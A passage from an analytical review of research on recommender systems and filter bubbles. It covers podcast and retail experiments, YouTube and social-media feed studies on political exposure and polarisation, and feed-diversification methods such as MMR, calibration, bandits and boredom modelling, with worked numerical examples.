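"Listeners" are users who streamed at least one podcast, and the difference between them measures how far each person's mix of categories is from the average mix. (One table in the paper prints the change in entropy with a plus sign, but the text and the other results make clear that entropy fell.) Personalisation narrowed what each person listened to and made listeners less like each other, as Pariser had predicted. The narrowing was small in absolute terms, equivalent to a drop from about 1.9 to 1.7 equally used categories, out of the 13 that Spotify used.

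Average entropy per listener fell by 11.5%, but the average across all users, including those who streamed nothing, rose by 21.2%. The whole rise came from a 36.3% increase in the number of listeners under personalisation, since someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero (1.363 × 0.885 ≈ 1.21). A company that reported only the figure for all users could present the experiment as a success for variety.

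The 11.5% fall comes from comparing only people who listened. This brings back some of the bias that random assignment had removed, because the personalised shelf drew in people who would otherwise not have listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on those who would have listened either way, and found a similar fall of 0.070. This estimate assumes that these people behave like those the shelf drew in, after accounting for age, gender and length of membership.

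Category tags also make the narrowing hard to measure. When a podcast had several tags, the researchers divided each stream equally among them, so a person who streams a single podcast with two tags has an entropy of 0.69. People drawn in by the personalised shelf streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each. Some of the measured narrowing may have occurred because the network picked podcasts with fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much.

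Listeners' entropy was 17.7% lower on the home screen and 3.3% lower in the rest of the app. Holtz and colleagues see the drop elsewhere in the app as a sign that recommendations may change what people look for by themselves. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the shelf and went back to it through search or their library. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. The experiment did not test the feedback loop, because the recommendations stayed the same for the whole two weeks and the shelf vanished as soon as a user tried a podcast.

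### Shopping: a randomised experiment

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) compares visitors who saw recommendations with a control group that saw none. The data come from the Canadian website of a large North American retailer and cover 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that people had viewed along with the current one. Another tenth saw products that people had bought along with it, and the rest saw no panel. The system recalculated its recommendations every three days.

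Both panels concentrated views and purchases on fewer product categories, and the effect was stronger for the panel that used purchase data. To check this, Lee and Hosanagar randomly shuffled users between the groups 1,000 times and almost never found a gap as large as the real one. Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so the niche share fell. Judging from people's purchases, this may have happened because recommendations led shoppers to new kinds of product, but led similar shoppers to the same ones.

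Lee and Hosanagar found no narrowing for individuals, and if anything a slight broadening. Later papers often cite this as evidence that recommenders do not reduce individual variety, but the measure could hardly have detected a change. Only 1.5% of users bought anything, and those who did averaged about 2.5 purchases. The researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for each person across all 963 of the site's subcategories at the level they used. Someone who buys one item scores 0.9990, and someone who buys two items from different subcategories scores 0.9979. The score therefore depends mostly on how much a person buys. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel averaged 2.56 purchases, against 2.44 in the control group, which alone could make their purchases look more varied.

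The two experiments also had conflicting results for the platform as a whole, since personalisation reduced concentration on Spotify and increased it at the retailer. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in measures, algorithms and settings, but both teams calculated a Gini coefficient, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. The control groups probably matter more. Spotify's control group saw a list of hits, and almost any personalised list will spread attention more widely than that. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations. Collaborative filtering favours products with many past views or purchases, so adding it to a site with no recommendations can easily concentrate sales. The same site could therefore produce both results, depending on which control group is used.

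Evidence on whether users become more alike is also split. In *Will the Global Village Fracture*, an analysis of archival data, Hosanagar and co-authors found that people's purchases overlapped more after they received personalised recommendations. Part of the increase came from volume, because two people who each buy more are more likely to have something in common. The rest came from people buying a more similar mix of products. Holtz and colleagues found that listeners became less alike, but they again compared personalised recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, which pulls everyone towards the same few.

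### Reviews and newer evidence

Summaries of this research can easily mislead readers. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* says Anderson and colleagues found that personalised recommendations increase individual variety, but the same sentence reports that user-driven listening was more varied. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) describe Holtz and colleagues' experiment as a correlational study of Reddit. They also cite Anderson and colleagues, who studied Spotify, as evidence that variety fell on Twitter.

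The systematic review by Areeb and co-authors (2023) is more useful as an overview of the field than as an estimate of the effect, because it covers measurements, statistical methods and arguments about incentives, which cannot be combined into a single estimate. It includes a method by Cai and co-authors for estimating the effect of recommending particular items without a randomised trial. The method uses a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which others, to correct for differences that would distort a simple comparison. The review also covers an essay by Hildebrandt on how the pursuit of sales and advertising revenue can lead to filter bubbles. The objections of Michiels and co-authors and of Albert and colleagues apply here too, since the reviewed studies may define a filter bubble differently.

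*Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) compares users' histories on the location-sharing service Gowalla with the recommendations that standard models made for them. An algorithm sorted users and items into communities whose members interact mostly with each other. Items from a user's own community made up 78% of the average history but 90% of the top 20 recommendations. Users with the most mixed histories were an exception, and received recommendations slightly more mixed than their histories. The results support the idea that recommenders exaggerate existing leanings, and they cover what users would be shown, which the Spotify and retail studies did not measure. But the models ran on stored data, so no users saw or responded to the recommendations.

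Every user in Sukiennik and colleagues' short-video logs had a personalised feed, so we can't tell how much of the fall in broad topics would have happened without personalisation. *PersonaAct* had no unpersonalised comparison either. The data on music are far better, but Anderson and colleagues' results on narrowing are observational. Holtz and colleagues' 11.5% is the most useful estimate of the effect's size among these studies, but it describes beginners trying a podcast or two, not people who have used a feed for years.

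A longer experiment would need to withhold personalisation from a random group for months while the recommender kept retraining for everyone else. Large platforms already have some of the necessary setup. Spotify keeps a group of randomly chosen users out of all experiments on its home screen, though Holtz and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Outside researchers have fewer options. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a publicly funded service that has sent subscribers personalised newsletters of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Its subscribers have agreed to take part in research, so academics can test their own recommenders on a long-term group of readers, but so far only with news.

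## Testing whether the recommender narrows political news and opinion

A political feed can affect which views people see, what they then read or watch, and what they think. Studies often merge these outcomes. The main political worry is that a one-sided feed makes opinions more extreme or makes people dislike the other side more. Political scientists call that dislike affective polarisation, and usually measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100. It can change while opinions on policy stay the same, and vice versa.

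### Scripted accounts on YouTube

The cheapest design replaces human viewers with software. Researchers open accounts on a platform, have the software watch a predetermined set of videos on each, and record what the platform recommends. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, describe an audit of this kind by Haroon and co-authors, who ran 100,000 scripted accounts. Haroon's team argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations.

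An audit measures exposure directly, but not how much of it the recommender caused. Suppose an account with a right-wing history clicks only on recommendations, and 40% of what it then watches is highly partisan. The recommender is a moderating influence if a real viewer with that history would have chosen 60% highly partisan content, and a radicalising one if the viewer would have chosen 20%.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added the missing comparison:

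1. They took real viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of US desktop users. They picked 125 of them, including far more heavy viewers of far-right channels than a random draw would contain.
2. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of a history, so YouTube had the same information about each.
3. One bot went on to watch the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The others followed fixed rules: take the top "up next" video, take a random video from the sidebar, or take a random video from the homepage.
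4. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

The difference was positive under all three rules, so the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. For viewers of centrist news, the difference was very small. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for every far-right video among the first 60, on a scale where the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) is 0.08, so twenty such videos would increase it by at least half a standard deviation.

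The team also tested how quickly YouTube responds when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. After 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos had disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

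These results count against the idea that YouTube pulls people towards extremes, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. But the real viewers had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, possibly for years, so the formula's measure of preference includes any taste that earlier recommendations had created. The scores also measure average slant rather than the range of views, so a bot that drifted from far-right commentary to cookery would probably count as more moderate even if it had been shown no opposing arguments. And because bots have no opinions, they can't show whether recommendations change people's minds.

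### People choosing from slanted recommendations

To study opinions, Liu's team built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one chosen at random. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced version, two did. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and answered surveys a week before and immediately afterwards. Liu's team recruited 8,883 people across these three experiments and a fourth that used fixed sequences of videos.

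The slanted version raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share by 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points. Nearly all the effects on opinions, measured on a policy scale from 0 to 1, were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same minimum-wage study.

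Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, starting with a conservative video rather than a liberal one left people slightly more conservative, so the surveys could detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, video sequences that grew more extreme affected opinions no more than sequences that stayed at the same level.

Liu and colleagues defend the short sessions by noting that the typical persuasion experiment they reviewed exposed people to its material for 101 seconds. That is a fair response to the objection that 23 minutes could never change a mind, but it doesn't address the claim that a feed changes people's views over years, which they acknowledge they could not test. Their recommendations also came from YouTube's general network of related videos, not from each participant's history.

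### Switching feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Before platforms ran experiments that changed real users' feeds, the main evidence on political exposure came from observation. In 2015 Bakshy and co-authors compared the news that Facebook users' friends had shared with the news that reached their feeds. According to Koley and Digrajkar, the study found that ranking cut exposure to "cross-cutting" news, or news from the other political side, by 5–8%. But the data covered only the small minority of users who had declared themselves liberal or conservative on the site.

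During the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's owner, Meta, ran a set of randomised experiments with outside academics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while the amount of uncivil content they saw on Facebook fell. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

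Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, targeted the supposed bubble itself. For 23,377 consenting users, split at random into two groups, they compared the normal feed with one that pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. A third experiment removed reshared posts. The table compares all three on Facebook. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the shares for the normal, chronological and no-reshares feeds, and Nyhan and colleagues give those for the feed with like-minded sources pushed down:

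| Feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources | All others | Like-minded posts per opposing post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 2.6 |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | 1.3 |

Switching the algorithm off did not change the balance between like-minded and opposing sources. The algorithm had favoured both about equally over sources with no clear leaning. On this measure, the tilt towards users' own side came mostly from whom they had chosen to follow, which makes it more an echo chamber than a filter bubble.

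The categories describe who posted something, regardless of what it said. Political content and news each made up about 7% of what the median user saw, so a post from a like-minded source was more often something like a family photo than a political argument. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, which is a large number of people on a platform with 231 million monthly users in the country.

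Pushing down like-minded sources affected consumption less than exposure. Users engaged less with like-minded content in total because they saw less of it, but they became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. They engaged more with content from opposing sources in total, but less per post. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, including affective polarisation and the extremity of people's views. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

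Another study from the project tracked links to political news among 208 million users and measured how far liberals and conservatives formed separate audiences. As Iyer summarises it, the audiences who saw a story were more separate than those who could have seen it, and the audiences who clicked, liked or shared it were more separate still. This is compatible with the steady ratio of 2.6, because that ratio covers everything in the feed, and political news links made up about 4% of what users saw. The audience study was also observational, so it cannot cleanly distinguish how much of the extra separation came from the algorithm and how much from the users.

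### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

All of Meta's participants had used the algorithm before the experiment. If it had already changed their views, or the accounts they followed, switching it off for three months might not undo the change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test this because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of its participants had chosen the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other for seven weeks, without X's involvement.

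Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on changed several outcomes compared with those who stayed put:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.
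- The share who followed at least one conservative account was 11.7%, against 8.0%.

Across the policy and news questions combined, opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. As on Facebook, switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any political attitude, even though that half of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

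The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and would have kept seeing their posts after returning to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this partly explains why switching the algorithm off has so little effect. They cannot rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed differ in personality from those who accept the default, and react differently to the same posts.

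This result is the strongest evidence here that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but it is not evidence of a filter bubble, which would have shown each side more of its own views. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups. For Democrats, the share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, which made their feeds slightly more mixed. For Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, which barely changed the balance. Opinions still seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this firmly. The result depends on one platform, its owner and the period, and an algorithm that leaned left or did not lean at all could have had different effects.

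### Reordering a live feed in the browser

Switching an algorithm on or off changes many things at once. With a browser extension, researchers can change only one kind of content, and they do not need the platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign.

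Each time a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked them for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed. In a separate experiment, it inserted extra ones from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. The extension changed nothing for three days and then reordered the treatment groups' feeds for seven.

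People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate a change of this size to about three years of the long-term rise in US hostility. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but not in the survey taken afterwards. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly.

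The evidence for the warming effect is moderate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The study also took place in the middle of a campaign and recruited only people whose feeds already contained a fair amount of politics. For these reasons, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising the size of the effect.

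*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports a related result for Twitter, before it became X. Users rated their feelings after each post they read. Posts picked by the engagement-based algorithm left them with a worse view of their political opponents and a better view of their own side than posts from the chronological timeline did. The ratings do not show whether these immediate reactions last.

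### Which results really conflict

| Study | Views shown | Views consumed | Opinion or hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Less partisan on recommended paths | Not measured in people | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | One-sided by design | Moved towards the slant | Almost no change |
| Guess and colleagues, chronological feed | Less from both sides on Facebook | Less activity overall | No significant change |
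| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | Less from own side, more from the other | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | More conservative posts, fewer news outlets | More conservative accounts followed | Opinions moved right, hostility unchanged |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | No significant change in engagement | Hostility fell or rose by about 2 points |

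Considering the outcomes separately resolves much of the apparent disagreement. In the experiment on X, opinions changed but hostility did not, so one headline could cite it to say that algorithms change politics and another to say that they don't. Its results also agree with Meta's on the only change both tested, switching an algorithm off.

The two studies that changed exposure most directly had different results on hostility. Nyhan's team removed a third of like-minded content from people's feeds and found no effect, while Piccardi's team moved hostile posts and found an effect within a week. Sample size does not explain the difference. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan's team could have detected a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02 standard deviations, and Piccardi's effect of 2 points on the warmth scale is 0.1 standard deviations if answers have a standard deviation of about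 20 points. A likelier reason is that the two teams changed different things. Demoting like-minded sources cut the uncivil share of the feed only from 3.15% to 2.81%, whereas the browser extension Piccardi's team used removed 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen.

This suggests that, for a platform that wants to reduce hostility, the tone of posts matters more than the balance between the two sides. Showing people more posts from the other side is also risky. Piccardi and colleagues cite some field experiments in which this reduced polarisation and others in which polarisation increased.

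### The dispute over people's own choices

Sceptics of the filter bubble hold that feeds mostly reflect what people already want. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that individual preferences largely determine what people watch on YouTube, and Nyhan's team suggests that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views. The steady ratio on Facebook and the small changes in attitude support this position. The evidence for strong preferences is weaker in the copy of YouTube, where people picked videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. But they often could not tell a video's slant from its thumbnail, which may have hidden stronger preferences.

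Critics reply that the experiments are too short, since even three months, which is long for an experiment, is brief compared with a decade on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues agree that they could not measure the cumulative effect of earlier use, and call for longer studies and studies of new users. They compared long-standing and recent members and found no difference. The experiment on X makes the criticism more credible, because it found an effect among people new to the algorithm that experiments on existing users would have missed.

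The critics also object that these experiments change one user's feed at a time. A person who moves to a chronological feed still sees posts from friends who kept the algorithmic one, and those friends share what the algorithm showed them. The treatment and control groups therefore differ less than a network where everyone uses the algorithm would differ from one where nobody does.

Experiments that change the feeds of only a few users can also miss the effect of ranking on what people post. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and activists may produce more of them. Suppose this raises the angry share of all posts from 10% to 15%, and ranking then lifts it to 17% in algorithmic feeds. An experiment that moves a few users to a chronological feed would measure the two-point gap between 17% and 15% but miss the earlier five-point rise, because both groups read the same writers. *Engagement,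 user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to Guess's null result, and Liu and colleagues concede that they too held the supply of videos largely fixed.

Some critics distrust the Facebook results because Meta was involved in the research. Michael Wagner, the academic appointed as the project's observer, said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. But he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, and the outside academics had the final say over the analysis. The experiment on X did not depend on the company, and also found no effect from switching the algorithm off.

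The objections about length and supply show that these experiments could have missed large effects, but they don't show that such effects exist. Testing for them would require changing the ranking for whole communities, such as everyone in randomly chosen cities, so that writers there had different incentives from writers elsewhere. Only a platform could do this, and posts shared between cities would still weaken the comparison.

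## Widening a feed without a language model

Engineers had ways of widening a feed long before language models, so a language model has to outperform the best of those methods, not just an unmodified recommender. The easiest methods rearrange a list the recommender has already produced. Others change which items the system tries out on users, and the hardest to implement change how the system learns.

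### Reordering the list

The classic method comes from document search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to stop near-copies of one article from filling the top of the results. Their rule, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), builds a list one item at a time. At each step it picks the remaining item with the highest value of

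λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

In a recommender, relevance is the ranking model's score. With λ at 1, the rule ranks items by relevance alone, and lower values give more weight to variety. Suppose the system has already chosen item A, a football video. Item B is another clip of the same match, with relevance 0.85 and similarity 0.9 to A. Item C is a cookery video, with relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.1 to A.

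| Weight on relevance (λ) | Item B | Item C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.425 − 0.45 = −0.025 | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | C |
| 0.8 | 0.68 − 0.18 = 0.50 | 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46 | B |

The choice switches at a weight of about 0.76. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, so engineers have to find it by experiment. MMR needs little computation. Picking ten items from 200 candidates takes fewer than 2,000 comparisons if the program stores each candidate's highest similarity to any item already picked. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) still calls MMR a strong baseline.

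A common alternative, the determinantal point process, scores a whole set of items at once. For two items, the usual form multiplies their squared relevances by 1 − similarity², which shrinks towards zero as the items become more alike. B contributes a factor of 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²), or 0.14, and C contributes 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²), or 0.36, so C is chosen again.

Widening a feed can sharply reduce clicks. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a ten-day live test on about 400,000 users. Reordering the recommendations raised the platform's diversity score by 12.1% but cut the click-through rate by about 37%. A version that ignored each user's relevance scores raised diversity by 14.6% and cut the click-through rate by about 46%, a much larger loss of clicks for little extra diversity.

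Other tests were less discouraging. *DEGR* (2026), a reordering system on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD, raised click-through by 1.22% in a seven-day test, compared with 0.72% without its diversity constraint. These figures show that such a constraint doesn't have to reduce clicks, but they don't show whether shoppers saw more kinds of product. In *FedFlex* (2025), a trial with Netflix series, MMR lowered click-through and had mixed effects on variety. Most participants had no clear preference between the original and reordered lists, but the sample was too small to draw firm conclusions from any of these results.

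Reordering can't widen a feed when the candidates are already narrow. If retrieval returns 200 football videos, MMR can pick ten that differ from each other, but all ten will be about football.

### Matching the list to the user's past

MMR diversifies a list without considering how much of each topic the user wants. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, instead proposes that the list should have the same mix of genres as the user's history.

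A recommender trained for accuracy may offer only romances to a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If it has only the genre shares to work from, predicting romance every time is right 70% of the time, while predicting each genre in proportion to its share is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Adding data on which films are popular may not change this. Steck estimated from MovieLens data that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely a choice as the tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance is a more likely choice than the top action film.

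Steck measures the mismatch between history and list as

mismatch = sum over genres of p × ln(p / q)

where p is a genre's share of the history and q is its share of the list, adjusted slightly to avoid dividing by zero. For this user, a list of seven romances and three action films scores 0, an eight-to-two list scores 0.03, and ten romances score 1.13. The method then builds the list one film at a time to maximise

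(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × mismatch

Here a higher λ means more calibration, the reverse of its role in MMR. Steck tested ten-film lists on stored ratings from about 140,000 MovieLens users. Recall is the share of held-back test films that appeared in the list.

| λ | Recall | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no calibration) | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
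| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

A calibration setting of 0.5 removes 60% of the mismatch and loses 5% of the recall, but full calibration loses more than half of the recall. Calibration works well for restoring minor interests that the recommender has crowded out.

Calibration cannot add a new interest, because a genre missing from the user's history has a target share of zero, and recommending it increases the mismatch. Steck acknowledges that this may keep users in a filter bubble, and suggests blending the target with a mix that includes every genre. With ten genres and a 20% share for an even mix, a target of 70% romance and 30% action becomes 58% romance, 26% action and 2% for each of the other eight. Steck's experiments did not include this extension. It also sets the share of each unfamiliar genre without regard to the particular user.

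Calibration can itself narrow a feed if the target keeps changing. The two-topic feed that ended up 97% sport divided its space in proportion to the user's latest clicks, so it was in effect calibrated to the previous round. Calibrating to the user's whole history would slow the narrowing but not stop it.

### Exploring with a bandit

To find an interest that is missing from a user's history, the system has to explore. It could pick items at random, though mild randomness did not raise escape potential in Feng and colleagues' simulations. A bandit algorithm chooses more carefully, dividing its picks between items that have done best so far and items it has barely tried. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler has to divide coins between machines in the same way. A contextual bandit also uses information about the user and the items.

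A standard version, LinUCB, picks the option with the highest value of

estimated appeal + α × uncertainty

In the simplest case, where each topic is separate, the estimate is clicks / (times shown + 1) and the uncertainty is 1 / √(times shown + 1). With α set to 1, one user's scores might be:

| Topic | Times shown | Clicks | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 99 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
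| Cookery | 24 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Pottery | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The system shows pottery despite its low estimate because it has so little evidence about pottery. If the user skips the video, pottery's score falls to 0.65 and the system shows football next. If the user clicks, the score rises to 0.85 and the system shows pottery again. With α at 0.5, the system would have shown football first. In the full version, items share features, so a response to pottery also changes the scores for woodwork.

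A large platform cannot score millions of items this way for each request. Song, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Show Me the Whole World*, note that companies therefore tend to use bandits late in the process, on a small set of candidates. By then, retrieval has already discarded most items unrelated to the user's past. Their hierarchical bandit explores during retrieval instead:

1. They describe each item with numbers learned from its content and from which items the same users click. They group similar items into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, to form a tree.
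2. For each request, the system starts at the top of the tree and uses LinUCB to choose a branch, for example hobbies, then crafts, then pottery. At the end of the path, another bandit picks one item.
3. The user's response updates the estimates for every branch on the path.

With ten branches at each of six levels, the system can reach any of a million clusters by scoring only 60 branches. But a wrong choice near the top rules out every cluster under the right branch. A second version therefore keeps several branches open and splits a branch into smaller ones only after repeated trials with good responses.

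Song and colleagues compared the methods on simulated users and let each method compute at most 50 scores per turn. With 4.2 million products from the shopping site Taobao, plain LinUCB earned a total reward of 212 over 2,000 rounds, the tree earned 699 and the second version earned 807. On Microsoft News data, the totals were 358, 918 and 867, respectively. The simulator had learned its users' tastes from the same platforms' logs, so these gains show that the search was faster but don't show whether real people would welcome what it found.

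The bandits also produced better training data. Song and colleagues let several systems serve 200 users with varied tastes, then trained a separate recommender on each system's records. On Taobao, the recommender trained on the bandits' records ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one about 65% of the time, compared with 53–55% for those trained on conventional systems' records.

In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues describe a hierarchical bandit that Google ran on a short-video platform with billions of users. The bandit chose the next topic cluster, and an ordinary model picked videos from it. They consider the bandit "still subject to the feedback loop" because it trained on cases already in the system where a viewer moved from some topics to another. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale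 Recommendation Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism of a bandit built on a neural network.

A bandit gives extra credit to the topics it has the least data on, but exploring from scratch takes too many recommendations. Google's tree had 761 clusters at the level in use, so showing a viewer three videos from each would take 2,283 videos, most of them unwelcome. Platforms instead learn from the logs of all their users. If those logs contain thousands of viewers who moved from football to cars, and almost none who saw pottery after football, the model has good evidence for recommending cars and very little for pottery. Raising α would make it recommend pottery more often, but also hundreds of other topics with equally little evidence. Platforms are reluctant to do this because they lose engagement in the short term, although *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) argues that exploration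 can still benefit users in the long run.

Song and colleagues' tree adds its own bias because clicks help determine which items share a branch. Google grouped its videos by titles, hashtags, images and sound, which avoids that bias, but the bandit must still learn transitions from the log.

### Changing the training data

Retraining a recommender takes more work than reordering its results, but can be as simple as editing the training examples. Anand, Yang and Zhao (2021), in *Mitigating Filter Bubbles within Deep Recommender Systems*, did this with data on 2,000 users of the streaming site Twitch. They duplicated the examples in which a user with a narrow history watched a streamer from an unfamiliar community. Their diversity index, the chance that two recommended streamers belong to different communities, rose from 0.156 to 0.256, while recall in the top ten fell only from 0.480 to 0.471.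 Duplicating random examples raised the index only to 0.162, so the choice of examples mattered.

Removing examples that reinforced a bubble worked barely better than removing random ones, with an index of 0.176 against 0.172. Doing both nearly doubled the original index, but recall fell by about 0.043. Anand and colleagues used a very simple recommender and a single dataset, so the size of these effects may differ on a large platform.

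### Modelling boredom

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, change what the recommender tries to achieve. Their counterfactual interactive recommender system treats a filter bubble as overexposure, in which a user sees so much similar material that it stops being satisfying. It assumes that

satisfaction = interest / (1 + overexposure)

overexposure = user's sensitivity × item's tendency to tire × sum over earlier items of exp(−time since the earlier item × distance between the items / τ)

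where τ is an adjustable constant. Suppose the first two factors are 1 and the user has just watched two dance videos with identical tags. The distance between another such video and each of them is 0, so each adds exp(0), or 1, to overexposure. An interest of 0.9 in the new video then gives a satisfaction of 0.9/3, or 0.3. A cookery video with an interest of 0.5 and almost no overexposure scores about 0.5, so it's the better choice. The formula has a quirk: because it multiplies time by distance, a video with identical tags counts in full for the rest of the session, however long ago the user watched it.

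The system first learns a model of each user's interests and sensitivity from logs. It is then trained on this model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error aimed at the highest total reward over a whole session. The method is "counterfactual" because the model predicts how satisfied a user would have been with a sequence of videos that the platform never showed.

To support the boredom assumption, Gao and colleagues examined 34 million views by 7,176 users of Kuaishou in one week. People watched a smaller part of a video, and spent less time in its comments, when they had seen more videos with the same tag in the past hour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who skip quickly fit more videos into an hour, so short viewing could instead cause the high counts. The users were also unusually active, averaging almost 700 views a day.

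Gao and colleagues then ran simulated sessions using Kuaishou data in which nearly every user had watched every video, so they did not have to guess how users would react to videos they hadn't seen. A session ended when a new recommendation was too similar to recent ones. Their system learned to keep sessions going for the maximum of 100 recommendations and earned the highest total satisfaction. A simple bandit algorithm led at first, but then kept recommending the same few items. It had the highest satisfaction per recommendation but the shortest sessions. When the researchers made the simulated users very quick to quit, the new system lost its advantage and sometimes did worse than ordinary recommenders.

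The researchers' own rule for ending sessions penalised the same repetition that their system had learned to avoid. The test therefore shows that the system can plan recommendations that prevent boredom if people behave roughly as assumed. It doesn't show that people discover anything new, since a system can prevent boredom by alternating between two topics the user already likes, such as dance and cookery.

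### Weakening the pull of communities

Tang and colleagues, who found that recommenders exaggerate users' leaning towards their own community, also built a method to counteract it. While the recommender learns to predict engagement, a second network tries to identify each user's and item's community from the numbers that the recommender has learned. The recommender's training rewards it for making this harder:

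training loss = recommendation loss − β × second network's error

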